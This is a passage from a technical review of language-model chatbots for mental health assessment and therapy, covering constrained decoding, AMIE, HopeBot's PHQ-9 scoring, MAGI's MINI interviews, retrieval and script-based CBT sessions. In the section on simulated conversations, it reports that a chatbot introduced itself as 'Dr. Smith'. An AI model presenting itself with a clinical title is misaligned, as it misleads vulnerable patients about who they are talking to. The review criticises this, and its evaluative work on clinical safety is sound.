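Using single letters as codes also prevents the mask from distorting the relative probabilities of the permitted answers. Suppose the model has to write its code in words instead, and its probabilities for the complete answers are 0.55 for "not sure", 0.40 for "several days" and 0.05 for "not at all". The grammar forbids "not sure", but the mask works one token at a time, so it allows "not" as the start of "not at all". "Not" therefore keeps its combined probability of 0.60, and once the software has drawn it, the only permitted continuation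 is "at all". The software records "not at all" 60% of the time, although the model gave "several days" eight times the probability. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this kind of masking as myopic. Methods that correct for it only approximate the right probabilities and take more computation.

### A clinical use: AMIE

The best-documented clinical use of constrained decoding is in AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE's two components, both built on Google's Gemini models. One chats with the patient, and the other writes a management plan listing the tests, treatments and follow-up the patient needs.

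The planning component first searches 627 clinical guidelines and picks about six that seem relevant. Meanwhile it writes four draft plans, then merges them into a final one with the guidelines in its prompt. Constrained decoding forces its output into a fixed structure: an analysis of the patient, then a list of goals, then the plan, with a place for citations beside every item. In simplified form, the part of the schema that deals with citations looks like this:

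```python
Guideline = Literal["ng136", "bmj26"]    # IDs of the guidelines just retrieved

class PlanItem:
    action: str                  # any text
    sources: list[Guideline]     # only IDs from the line above
```

The software rebuilds the list of permitted IDs for each patient, so the model cannot make the common error of citing a guideline that doesn't exist or that the search didn't find. But the schema does not check whether the cited guideline supports the action, and it allows the list of sources to be empty. Palepu and colleagues print a sample plan in which several items have no citation, including one that recommends a painkiller.

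A randomised, blinded study compared the whole AMIE system with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases. Actors played each patient over three text-chat visits, once with AMIE and once with a doctor. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them. AMIE did at least as well as the doctors overall, with the clearest differences in treatment recommendations.

| Treatment recommendations rated favourably (AMIE / doctors) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
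|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the guidelines | 89% / 75% | 91% / 76% | 93% / 81% |
| Refer explicitly to a guideline | 98% / 86% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 88% |
| Are precise enough | 94% / 67% | 90% / 70% | 91% / 70% |

Palepu and colleagues tested the retrieval, the drafts, the extra training and the schema together, so their results can't show how much of this came from the schema. In a smaller comparison on 20 other cases, the structured format beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but the judge was another Gemini model, which rated the machine-written plans above the human experts' reference plans at least 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that such judges are biased.

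The patients were also actors with scripted illnesses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from real patients before their urgent care appointments, and nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), points out that doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE in its earlier study with real patients. Xing adds that general-purpose models matched AMIE on one benchmark, so its advantage may come more from progress in language models than from the system around them.

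AMIE is not a mental health system. The 100 cases in its main study came from cardiology, lung medicine, gastroenterology, neurology, and a group that combined obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. None came from psychiatry, though the paper includes a sample plan for a fictional patient with depression. The schema applies only to the plan, and the component that talks to the patient writes its replies as free text.

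There is almost no direct evidence on how well constrained decoding works in mental health dialogue. ProKnow scored questions but did not mask tokens, and no study testing the method in this setting has turned up so far, though one may exist. For now, the argument for using it there rests on its formal guarantee and on results from other fields.

### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

A model that has to follow a fixed output format while it works out an answer may do worse than one that writes freely. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning reduces what a model can compute. A grammar that makes the model code an answer as A, B, C or D, with nothing before the letter, is of this kind. In 2026, several teams measured the loss in practice and looked for its cause.

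Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions. The models answered freely, were asked in the prompt to use a format such as JSON (a common way of writing data as labelled fields), or were asked to use the format while software enforced it by masking tokens. For the six models whose weights are public, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The request did not lower the average accuracy of three newer commercial models, although one of them did much worse when its provider enforced formats other than JSON.

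In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found much larger losses in some models. Fan asked the models for a long JSON form with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. The software did not mask any tokens in this comparison, so the losses came from the request for that form.

| Model | Hard maths, free reasoning | Hard maths, reasoning inside JSON |
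|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 is one of the models that lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. Fan's longer form probably explains much of the difference, because Haiku often reached its token limit before finishing. A shorter form or a higher limit should help in such cases, but GPT-4o-mini did just as badly with four times the limit. On easier, school-level problems, the JSON form made no significant difference to any of the four models.

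Nguyen and colleagues view masking more favourably. They tested small and medium-sized open models with the same prompt, with and without the mask, and masking matched or improved accuracy. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that used some knowledge of the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. The two groups disagree partly because they marked answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues marked a correct answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it from the output, whereas Lee and colleagues used other methods to recover such answers. The stricter marking is more realistic for a chatbot, since a rule layer can only act on a score it can extract from the output.

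The teams largely agree that the model should reason in free text first and apply the format afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had a model write an unconstrained draft, then applied the mask to a second version based on it. With a very small model, accuracy on school-level maths problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%.

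A program that codes PHQ-9 answers could do the same in two steps:

```python
note = generate("How often does this user have the problem?", message)
code = generate(note, allowed=["A", "B", "C", "D", "unclear"])
```

For "maybe sometimes?", the note might read "The user hedges and does not say how often", which would make the code "unclear" more likely to be chosen. The gain in accuracy is hard to predict, because most of the tests used maths and logic problems. Coding a short reply may be more like Fan's easy problems, where the format did little harm. The note would still be worth keeping, because a clinician could compare it with what the user typed. But the note is unconstrained text, and if it misstates the user's answer to item 9, the second step will turn the mistake into a valid code.

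## HopeBot and MAGI: giving questionnaires and diagnostic interviews in conversation

HopeBot, a University College London chatbot, gives the PHQ-9 in conversation, so users can give answers that are too vague to score. Its developers give the example "maybe sometimes?" MAGI, which runs a full psychiatric interview, has the same problem, and misreading an answer there can also change which question comes next. Both systems use a language model to talk to the user and other components to keep the clinical procedure intact.

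### HopeBot's three phases

A HopeBot session begins with up to 20 turns of open conversation. The PHQ-9 comes next, one item at a time, and the session ends with personalised feedback. Users can type or speak, in English or Mandarin. Sessions took about 25 minutes on average in ten internal tests, whereas people usually complete the ordinary form in two or three minutes.

For the questionnaire phase, Guo and colleagues split the work between a language model and ordinary code. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, assigns each answer to one of the four categories, A to D. If an answer is too vague, GPT-4o asks a follow-up question that offers the standard options. Code outside the model then turns the letters into numbers and adds them up. In outline:

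```python
POINTS = {"A": 0, "B": 1, "C": 2, "D": 3}
total = 0

for item in PHQ9_ITEMS:
    code = classify(item, ask(item))             # GPT-4o: A, B, C, D or "unclear"
    while code == "unclear":
        code = classify(item, ask_again(item))   # offers the standard options
    total += POINTS[code]
```

This sketch's `for` loop guarantees that the program asks all nine items in order, whereas HopeBot's order depends on instructions in GPT-4o's prompt. Code guarantees that the scores are added correctly, but the total is still wrong if GPT-4o puts an answer in the wrong category.

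In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Guo, Lai and colleagues describe a crisis response. When a user enters a keyword from a set list, HopeBot interrupts the session and shows a prewritten message with services in the user's country. Their description of the safeguards doesn't mention a rule that responds to the item 9 score. A user who answers item 9 with "several days" has reported thoughts of death or self-harm without typing any word that a keyword list would contain. If HopeBot has no such rule, one would be easy to add because the program already has the score.

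### How HopeBot retrieves text

HopeBot adds passages from a document store to GPT-4o's prompt at every turn. This takes one step before the conversation and three during it.

1. The developers cut their documents into passages of up to 512 tokens, with a 20% overlap so that a sentence at the end of one passage often reappears in the next. An embedding model then converts each passage into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
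2. When the user sends a message, the same embedding model converts it into a list of numbers too. This list is the search query.
3. The software compares the query with the passages in three separate stores and takes the two closest from each.
4. It pastes these passages, up to six in total, into the prompt along with the whole conversation so far. GPT-4o then writes its reply.

A common way to measure closeness is cosine similarity. If q is the list for the query and p the list for a passage, then:

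similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the lists' overall size. A value near 1 means the embedding model placed the two texts close together, so they are usually about similar things.

HopeBot's first store holds a therapists' guide to brief CBT and 34 transcripts of CBT sessions, including role-plays and simulations from YouTube. The second contains two public collections of supportive conversations and mental health questions and answers. The third lists helplines in the UK and China.

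HopeBot has no relevance threshold, so it takes the two closest passages from each store even if neither is relevant. When a user describes a pleasant weekend, it still adds two entries from the helpline directory to the prompt. A developer could discard passages below a minimum similarity, but setting the minimum too high would sometimes remove a helpline that the user needed. Including a few irrelevant passages is probably better than leaving out a needed helpline, though they take up space in the prompt and could distract the model.

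The choice of query matters more. Suppose HopeBot has just asked item 9 and the user replies "yeah, most days", which becomes the whole query. It doesn't mention suicide or even low mood, so the closest passages in the therapy store could easily be about daily routines. GPT-4o may still reply well, because its prompt includes the conversation and therefore the question. But it would be relying on its training when the developers would most want it to have clinical guidance. Searching with both the chatbot's last question and the user's answer would often fix this. A safer option is to skip the search and have the code load fixed guidance whenever the conversation reaches item 9.

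Even a perfect search wouldn't guarantee a correct reply, because the model can depart from a retrieved passage just as it can from an instruction. If the prompt contains the correct helpline number, GPT-4o will very probably copy it, but it could still write a different number or leave the helpline out. The fixed crisis message avoids this risk because the model doesn't write it.

### Evidence on retrieval

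Guo and colleagues gave all their participants the version with retrieval, so their study can't show what retrieval contributed. It may have contributed little to the scores, because the PHQ-9 is not among the documents they list for the three stores, and the prompt contains the instructions for giving and scoring it.

*When Retrieval Helps* (2026) makes the kind of comparison missing here, testing four ways of answering single mental health questions using a small collection of public, guideline-oriented resources. One method always retrieves. Another is selective: the model drafts an answer from memory, and a gate triggers a search only if the question seems to need sources or raise a safety concern. Such a gate would avoid retrieving helpline entries for the user with the pleasant weekend. However, a single question normally contains all its context, so the comparison can't show how well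 retrieval handles a reply like "yeah, most days" in the middle of a conversation.

Other projects retrieve from more clinical sources. According to *Mentalic Net* (2025), one system searches the mental health part of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and another drafts therapy proposals from clinical guidelines. Researchers often score such systems with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference answer. A reply could score well on both and still omit a step that the guideline requires. Expert ratings are more useful, provided the experts can consult the guideline.

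Two small studies offer indirect evidence on the question. Morales Gil and colleagues summarise a 2024 pilot study that tried retrieval, worked examples and further training as ways to help GPT models identify symptoms in interview transcripts from ten people. Further training worked best. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a diagnostic program on the same 101 interviews. Both used the same model, but only one could look up ICD-11 and had to set out its evidence before naming a disorder.

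Two psychologists had concluded that 43 of the interviews supported a diagnosis and 58 did not. The version with ICD-11 ranked the psychologists' main diagnosis first in 29 of the 43, compared with 26 for the plain version. The difference was larger among the other 58, where the version with ICD-11 made no diagnosis in 39 cases and the plain version in 27. Access to the criteria may therefore do more to prevent unsupported diagnoses than to find the right ones. But the structured report could equally explain the improvement, since the researchers introduced both changes together.

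### How well HopeBot's scores agreed with the form

Guo and colleagues tested HopeBot with 132 adults, 68 from the UK and 64 from China. Each person filled in the PHQ-9 as an ordinary online form, then again with HopeBot. The intraclass correlation between the two totals was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.94), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This statistic compares the differences between a person's two scores with the differences between people. The totals were identical for 59 people (44.7%), and HopeBot's weren't systematically higher or lower than the form's.

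Yet 37 people (28%) ended up in an adjacent severity band. This is compatible with the high correlation because most bands are only five points wide. Totals differed for 73 people, by about 2.3 points on average, and a difference of that size will cross a boundary roughly half the time. Moves up and down nearly cancelled out, with 51 people in the lowest band on the form and 48 with HopeBot. A health service could therefore use either one to estimate how many people are depressed. The choice can still matter for an individual, because going from 9 to 10 changes the proposed action from watchful waiting to a treatment plan.

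The design probably made agreement look better than it would be in practice. Everyone completed the form first, in the same session, so they could remember their answers and repeat them to HopeBot. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the order or using separate sessions. It would also help to have some participants fill in the plain form twice, which would show how much answers change without the chatbot, and so how much of the 28% is due to it. The survey in the earlier version also asked participants to enter both totals themselves, which could have introduced copying errors.

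Most participants had few symptoms, with 93 of the 132 scoring below 10 on the form and only five scoring 20 or more. Agreement was lower among the 39 who scored at least 10, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79, partly because a narrower range of scores lowers the coefficient. Nearly nine in ten participants had a degree and almost two-thirds used language models regularly, so they may have found it easier than most patients to give HopeBot answers it could classify.

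The team also excluded 59 of the 191 people who enrolled: 32 left more than a fifth of the survey blank, 12 submitted incoherent or AI-generated answers, and 15 gave answers with no substance, such as single words. These exclusions are sensible for an opinion survey, but a person who writes one-word answers in a survey may well do the same with a chatbot. Short, vague answers are the hardest to turn into a score, so the study provides the least evidence about the users who would be hardest for HopeBot to assess.

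The main text gives results only for total scores, not for item 9 separately. If someone scored 8 on the form, including a 1 on item 9, and HopeBot recorded a 0 for that item but matched the other answers, its total would be 7. The median difference in this study was one point, so this would count as good agreement, even though HopeBot would have missed the one answer that calls for follow-up questions about suicide. A table of item 9 answers from both formats would show whether this happened.

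About 70% of participants preferred HopeBot to filling in the form on their own, whereas only 18% of users had preferred Marcus, an earlier PHQ-9 chatbot, to a conventional questionnaire. Of the 75 participants who explained which score they trusted more, 53 chose HopeBot's, often because it had given examples that helped them understand a question. Others felt its guidance made them overthink. These preferences don't show which score was more accurate, and no clinician interviewed the participants to check. When people disclosed strong emotions, HopeBot often repeated that it was not a licensed psychologist and told them to seek professional help.

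### MAGI and the MINI

Everyone who takes a questionnaire answers the same items, but the questions in a diagnostic interview vary by patient. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a structured interview that covers the major psychiatric disorders in 15 to 30 minutes. It works as a decision tree in which each answer determines whether the clinician asks more about a disorder or moves on.

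In MAGI, Bi and colleagues divide this work among four agents, which are components that each have one task.

- The navigation agent keeps track of the current place in the tree and moves to the next question.
- The question agent puts that question into conversational language, explains it if the person seems confused, and offers support if they seem upset.
- The judgement agent compares the answer with the MINI's criterion and reports whether the person meets it, doesn't meet it, or hasn't given enough information.
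- The diagnosis agent reads the finished interview and links each diagnostic criterion to the statements that support it.

If someone says they have been feeling hopeless, the navigation agent moves to how long this has lasted, then to appetite, then to sleep. The question agent can choose the wording but not the next topic. If an answer is unclear, the judgement agent requests another attempt. After five unproductive turns, MAGI makes the person choose between two options, one of them in the MINI's exact wording.

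MAGI's constraint is stronger than HopeBot's. An instruction to ask every item only makes skipping one unlikely, while a separate navigation agent takes the choice away from the model that writes the questions. But the navigation depends on the judgement agent reading answers correctly. If that agent misses a sign of suicidal thoughts, the interview returns to its broader screening questions and never reaches the deeper questions about risk, even though the navigation agent has followed the tree correctly. One misread answer can therefore remove a whole branch of the interview, whereas on a nine-item questionnaire it changes the score by at most three points.

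### What MAGI found and missed

In the first experiment, experts rated dialogues from MAGI and four simpler interviewers on scales from 1 to 5. The simplest was only told to conduct the interview. The others were given the role of a psychiatrist, extra diagnostic knowledge, or the MINI's tree without MAGI's four agents.

| Interviewer | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
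| Plain instruction | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| Psychiatrist role | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| Diagnostic knowledge | 3.54 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| MINI tree, single model | 3.52 | 3.48 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| MAGI | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.46 |

MAGI did best on three of the four measures, but all the differences were small. Giving a single model the MINI tree raised completeness by only 0.02 over a plain instruction. The measures are also general ratings of quality. Counting how many required questions each interviewer asked, skipped or asked out of order would have tested more directly whether MAGI follows the protocol.

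It isn't entirely clear who was interviewed. Bi and colleagues describe 1,002 interviews with participants from university mental health services, who consented and could be referred to a hotline and assessed by a clinician within 72 hours. But they also write that, because of ethical constraints, they built simulated patients for the different interviewers to talk to. Most likely, the first experiment used simulated patients and the second used the 1,002 real interviews.

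The second experiment tested the diagnosis agent. Two licensed psychologists labelled the interviews, and language models then tried to reach the same conclusions from the transcripts. Each model worked in three ways: with no special method, with free reasoning first, and with the diagnosis agent's method, which checks each symptom, its duration and any exclusions in turn. Bi and colleagues report only rates, but the rates fit just one set of whole numbers. For GPT-4o they are:

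| Condition (number of cases) | Cases found, no method | Cases found, MAGI's method | False alarms, no method | False alarms, MAGI's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (66) | 41 | 29 | 100 | 9 |
| Generalised anxiety (179) | 139 | 135 | 3 | 1 |
| Social anxiety (48) | 47 | 32 | 30 | 0 |
| Suicide risk (87) | 21 | 81 | 1 | 4 |

Without the method, GPT-4o missed 66 of the 87 people whom the psychologists considered at risk of suicide; with it, the model missed six. Two of the other three models improved by similar amounts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still missed 21 people with the method. One possible explanation is that the models applied a narrower definition of suicide risk than the psychologists did, and that explicit criteria corrected this.

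For depression, the same method raised the number of people GPT-4o missed from 25 to 37, and sensitivity fell in the other three models as well. Overall accuracy still rose from 87.5% to 95.4%, because false alarms dropped from 100 to nine and most participants weren't depressed. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Someone confirming a diagnosis wants few false alarms, but a screening service should not miss more than half of the depressed students.

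The strict checks probably caused this loss. A diagnosis of depression requires at least five symptoms over two weeks. If the interview didn't establish how long the fourth and fifth lasted, the method can't count them, so missing information has the same effect as a healthy answer. A fail-closed version would mark these people as undetermined and send them to a clinician.

This experiment also doesn't test the decision tree, because all three methods read the same finished transcripts. Bi and colleagues show that explicit criteria change the conclusions a model draws from an interview, but their only evidence that MAGI's navigation produces better interviews is the small differences in the first table.

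### A bigger tree and an interviewer without one

In *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a larger state machine from the SCID-5, another structured interview for psychiatric diagnosis. It has more than 130 states and covers depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each disorder has its own smaller state machine, which ends with the disorder either diagnosed or ruled out. Related symptoms are grouped, and in two of the depression groups at least five symptoms must be present before the interview continues toward a diagnosis.

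The SCID-5 lets a clinician rate each symptom as unclear, absent, below the threshold or at the threshold. Wan and colleagues first asked language models to do the same, but the models gave inconsistent ratings that trapped the interview in loops or triggered transitions that didn't exist. They therefore reduced the scale to "present" and "absent" and moved questions about duration and impairment into separate states, which preserves some of the information about severity. The change made the program stable, but without an "unclear" label, the program must record a symptom as present or absent when a user says "maybe sometimes?" instead of asking again. Keeping three labels and a limit on repeated questions, as MAGI does, might have avoided the loops while losing less information.

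The team built the system to generate training data, and no patients took part. One model played the doctor and another played patients from 502 invented medical records based on Reddit posts. At first the simulated patients agreed to almost every symptom, so the team added a check that made them say no to symptoms missing from their record. With the state machine making it ask every question in the right order, the doctor model identified the exact combination of disorders in only 31% of cases, compared with 22% without the state machine. It did well on depression and poorly on bipolar disorder. The simulated patients were also easier to diagnose than real ones in at least one way, because software made their answers match their records.

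By contrast, Mohammadi and colleagues gave their interviewer no questionnaire or tree. The interviewer keeps private notes on what it has learned and what is still unclear, consults ICD-11, and can use 60 pieces of written advice from experts, such as asking shorter questions when someone is guarded. The researchers compared it with the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, given a plain prompt. Each interview could last at most 16 exchanges of one question and one reply.

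The full system's first diagnosis was exactly right for 60.5% of 81 simulated patients, compared with 51.9% for the plain version. The researchers then randomly assigned volunteers in Iran to one version or the other and analysed 101 interviews. The full system agreed with the psychologists about whether to propose any diagnosis in 79.6% of its interviews, and the plain version in 65.4%. But the psychologists saw only the transcripts, so if a system never asked about mania, they might agree with it because they lacked the same information.

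Their ratings of the interviews suggest this concern is real. The full system scored higher on rapport and flow but slightly lower on diagnostic questioning, at 3.53 out of 5 against 3.68 for the plain version. So notes, expert advice and a reference book didn't make the questioning more thorough. A decision tree should help with this part of the interview, since it keeps a list of what remains to be asked.

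Crisis handling was also a problem. The system has a tool that ends the interview, displays a fixed referral message and flags the session for a person to review, but it runs only if the model calls it. The psychologists had concerns about crisis handling in two of the full system's 49 interviews. Across both versions, six sessions ended in a safety stop, and the analysis left out four of them because they had ended early. The records show that the referral message appeared, but not whether anyone contacted the person afterwards.

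We can't tell from these studies whether a chatbot interviewer should follow a decision tree or converse freely, because no one has tested both approaches on the same patients. Combining them seems most promising. Mohammadi and colleagues describe TalkToAlba, a system that starts with an open conversation and then uses structured questions to confirm what the user said. HopeBot's first two phases follow the same order.

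### Whether a reworded question is still valid

All these systems change the wording of a validated instrument to some degree. Guo and colleagues define their approach as preserving the instrument's structure, sequence and scoring logic, but don't mention its exact wording. MAGI deliberately rewords questions to fit what the person has said. Someone who has mentioned hobbies might be asked "Have your favorite activities felt less rewarding recently?", while someone who has talked about friends is asked about seeing them.

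Such questions sound natural, but the studies that validated an instrument tested particular wording. The PHQ-9's cut-off of 10 works for people who read its nine items, thought about the last two weeks and chose one of four frequencies. Wan and colleagues name the two-week period only in the first question of each group and then switch to "recently", because repeating the period sounded unnatural. "Recently" could mean three days or three months. Most people will probably keep the two weeks in mind, but some won't, and a symptom from months ago could count towards a current diagnosis of depression.

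*Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of a reworded questionnaire. The researchers turned the seven items of the Beck Depression Inventory Fast Screen, a short depression scale, into ten open questions. A version of ChatGPT asked these in a fixed order and scored the typed answers from 0 to 3 by comparing their meaning with the original options. The researchers gave this version and the PHQ-9 to 115 adults, 28 of whom had a psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression, and varied which came first.

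At a cut-off of 3, the reworded scale identified 25 of the 28 people with depression and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 87. The PHQ-9, at the cut-off that worked best in this group, identified 20 of the 28. But the original Beck scale uses a cut-off of 4, and at 4 the reworded version would have identified only 22. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 and measured its accuracy on the same people, so it will probably do somewhat worse in a new group. They excluded people with severe depression for safety reasons.

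Nobody in the main group took the original Beck scale, so the study can't separate the effect of the new wording from the quality of the scale. A separate group of 67 students took both versions, but only to say which they found more satisfying. Comparing those students' two scores would have been a simple way to measure the effect of the rewording.

Morales Gil and colleagues summarise a study that compared reworded questionnaires with the originals. ChatGPT-4 generated new versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and 200 people took part. Agreement with the originals was 0.80 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety, on the same kind of scale as HopeBot's 0.92. The best cut-off for the new PHQ-9 was 9.5, almost the same as the usual 10. For the new GAD-7 it was 6.5, well below the original's cut-off of 10 for moderate anxiety, although the right comparison depends on which level of anxiety the researchers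 were trying to detect. A developer who rewords a questionnaire can't assume that its old cut-offs still apply.

Another option is to treat the conversation as a new instrument and validate it separately. *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* compares an interview by a GPT model with standard rating scales for several disorders. Scores for different disorders had an average correlation of 0.43 on the rating scales and 0.25 in the GPT interviews. The researchers had predicted the lower correlation and consider it an advantage, since it could mean that the interview separates the disorders better. But random error also lowers correlations, so the result favours the interview only if its diagnoses are accurate too.

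The successful rewordings described here used the same words for every participant. MAGI's question agent writes new questions for each person, so there is no single instrument to validate. Changing the wording also makes it harder to follow someone over time. If a patient's PHQ-9 score falls from 9 to 6 after a period of watchful waiting, the clinician needs to know that the patient has changed, not the questions. This is less serious for the MINI, which gives a yes or no on each criterion instead of a score, but the judgement agent still has to decide whether an answer about favourite activities meets a criterion that is worded differently.

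A chatbot can avoid most of these problems by printing each item word for word and letting the model write only the text around it. If the user asks what an item means, the model can explain it, and the program can then show the original question and its four options again. In HopeBot's study, a third of participants asked for an explanation of an item or its scoring, so this would interrupt the conversation fairly often. MAGI already has the exact wording in its program but uses it only after five failed attempts. It would be safer to use the exact wording from the start, at least for questions about suicide.

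## Structured therapy sessions: scripts, states and Limbic's reasoning layer

A therapy protocol sets the order of a session's stages and what has to happen in each one, but the therapist chooses the words. In a typical CBT session, the therapist builds rapport, works out what the problem is, tries an exercise with the patient and brings the conversation to a close. A language model can write suitable sentences for any stage, but a chatbot also has to track which stage it is in and decide when to leave it.

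### Scripts that therapists can write

Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024), in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, propose a way for therapists to set the stages without programming. An expert writes a script in ordinary language and divides it into sections. Each section lists a few tasks and has a rule about where to go next. The researchers tried this with eight sections, based on a chatbot that psychologists had developed for a study of stress during the Covid pandemic:

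1. Greet the patient, ask their name and answer questions. Go to 2.
2. Ask how they are. Go to 3 if they want to explore the problem, or to 4 if they want an exercise straight away.
3. Explore the problem. Go to 4.
4. Suggest exercises and choose one together. Go to 5, 6 or 7.
5. Thought record (writing down a troubling thought and examining it). Go to 8.
6. Behavioural activation (planning activities that may lift the patient's mood). Go to 8.
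7. Relaxation. Go to 8.
8. Summarise the session, answer questions and say goodbye.

A section usually lasts several turns. Wasenmüller and colleagues put the whole section in the model's prompt instead of giving it a new instruction for every message, because patients answer questions before the chatbot asks them and wander off the subject. The model can then skip a task the patient has already dealt with, or follow a digression and come back.

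On each turn, the system goes through three steps:

```python
if is_complete(section, conversation):             # a language model judges
    section = choose_next(SCRIPT, conversation)    # a language model chooses
reply = write_reply(section, conversation)         # a language model writes
```

The researchers built two versions. In the first, the model did every step in a single output and wrote its judgement and choice of section as notes hidden from the patient. In the second, each step was a separate call. The model read the conversation as an outside observer for the first two calls, which made the judgement and chose the section, and replied as the therapist only in the third. All the calls used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The second version took 3.5 seconds per turn instead of 2.8 and used about 30% more input tokens.

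Both versions record which section the chatbot was in and when it changed sections. A clinician reviewing a bad session can see, for example, that the chatbot moved to the exercises after two messages. This would be much harder to find out if the chatbot worked from one long prompt.

### What the simulated conversations showed

No real patients took part in the test. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini played five patients based on published case examples. It was instructed to ask questions and sometimes challenge the therapist's advice. Wasenmüller and colleagues generated 50 conversations with each version, and each version changed section about 5.8 times per conversation. GPT-4o, a larger model, then judged whether each section was complete before the change and whether the next reply made sense.

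| At each change of section | One model call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| The script allowed the new section | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| The old section was really complete | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| The next reply fitted the conversation | 96.9% | 87.6% |

The completeness figures look terrible because they imply that both versions usually left a section too early. Wasenmüller and colleagues read the conversations and disagreed with the judge. They found no clear failures, only cases where the chatbot had followed its instructions a little loosely to keep the conversation flowing. Some of the problems the judge flagged do seem trivial, such as the chatbot not asking whether the patient had any more questions. A more serious one is that the chatbot summarised the patient's problem, then suggested exercises without waiting to hear whether the summary was right. A therapist who does that may spend the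 rest of the session on the wrong problem. All three researchers have ties to Aury, a company that develops a mental health chatbot, so it would be better to have independent clinicians read the same transcripts.

Using separate calls kept the chatbot closer to the script but made the conversation clumsier. When the second call chose a new section, its instructions seemed to pull the writing model away from what the patient had just said. The chatbot sometimes ignored a question, or asked "How are you doing today?" after the patient had already answered.

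The forbidden moves are the most informative errors. Based on the percentages, there were roughly 55 in the 100 conversations, and more than 80% of them went from section 4 to section 8, skipping the exercises. In almost every case the patient had turned down all the exercises or asked to stop, and the script had no rule for that. The model broke the script by ending the conversation, but a sensible therapist would have done the same. If the script had allowed that move, about 98% of all moves between sections would have followed the script.

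A developer could prevent forbidden moves entirely by using constrained decoding to limit the model to the sections the script allows. But with this script, that constraint would have pushed unwilling patients into an exercise. Valid output would still sometimes be wrong, as with the grammar that allowed only A to D.

The three measures also don't cover what the chatbot says within a section. In two example conversations it introduces itself as "Dr. Smith", a title that could easily mislead a patient. A conversation with that introduction could still score perfectly on all three.

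### Deciding when to leave a stage

The stages in a script are fixed, and anyone can read them. The uncertainty lies in the transitions, because a language model decides when a stage is finished. Suppose a session has 12 transitions and the model judges each one correctly 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 12 go right is:

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

Nearly a third of sessions would therefore include at least one wrong transition. For 95% of sessions to avoid such errors, the model would have to be correct 99.6% of the time. The model also has to judge the turns on which nothing should change. The simulated conversations lasted about 23 turns, and at 97% accuracy per turn, only about half would be free of errors.

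These errors probably cluster, as lapses in following instructions do. In the simulations, most of the forbidden moves happened at one point, with patients who had refused the exercises, so the same kinds of patient would keep getting faulty sessions.

Some errors also matter much more than others. If the model stays in a stage too long, the patient may have to answer an unnecessary question, but the model can move on at the next turn. If it leaves too early, a task may never be completed, and if it takes the wrong branch in an interview tree like MAGI's, it may skip a whole line of questioning. Ordinary code can reduce these risks without interpreting the conversation, for example by setting a minimum number of messages per stage, or a maximum so that the chatbot doesn't get stuck.

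### The Self-Attachment trial

A chatbot for the Self-Attachment Technique uses such minimums. In this self-help method, which draws on attachment theory, people imagine a caring bond between their adult self and their childhood self. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues built the chatbot as a state machine with 12 states in *Structure Matters* (2026).

The chatbot greets the user and asks how they feel. If the feelings are negative, it asks what caused them and offers more time to talk if the user needs it. It then asks whether the user would like an exercise. If the user agrees, the chatbot suggests an exercise, explains it and discusses how it went. If the user declines, the chatbot moves to the closing stage, a rule that Wasenmüller's script lacked.

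The chatbot uses code, language models and a classifier to make decisions. Code requires at least two messages from the user about feelings and at least two about the event behind them before an LLM judge decides whether the user has said enough. When the chatbot needs a yes-or-no answer, a classifier compares the reply with more than 40 Farsi expressions. Code also narrows the technique's 27 exercises to those suitable for that day of the programme, and a language model picks one.

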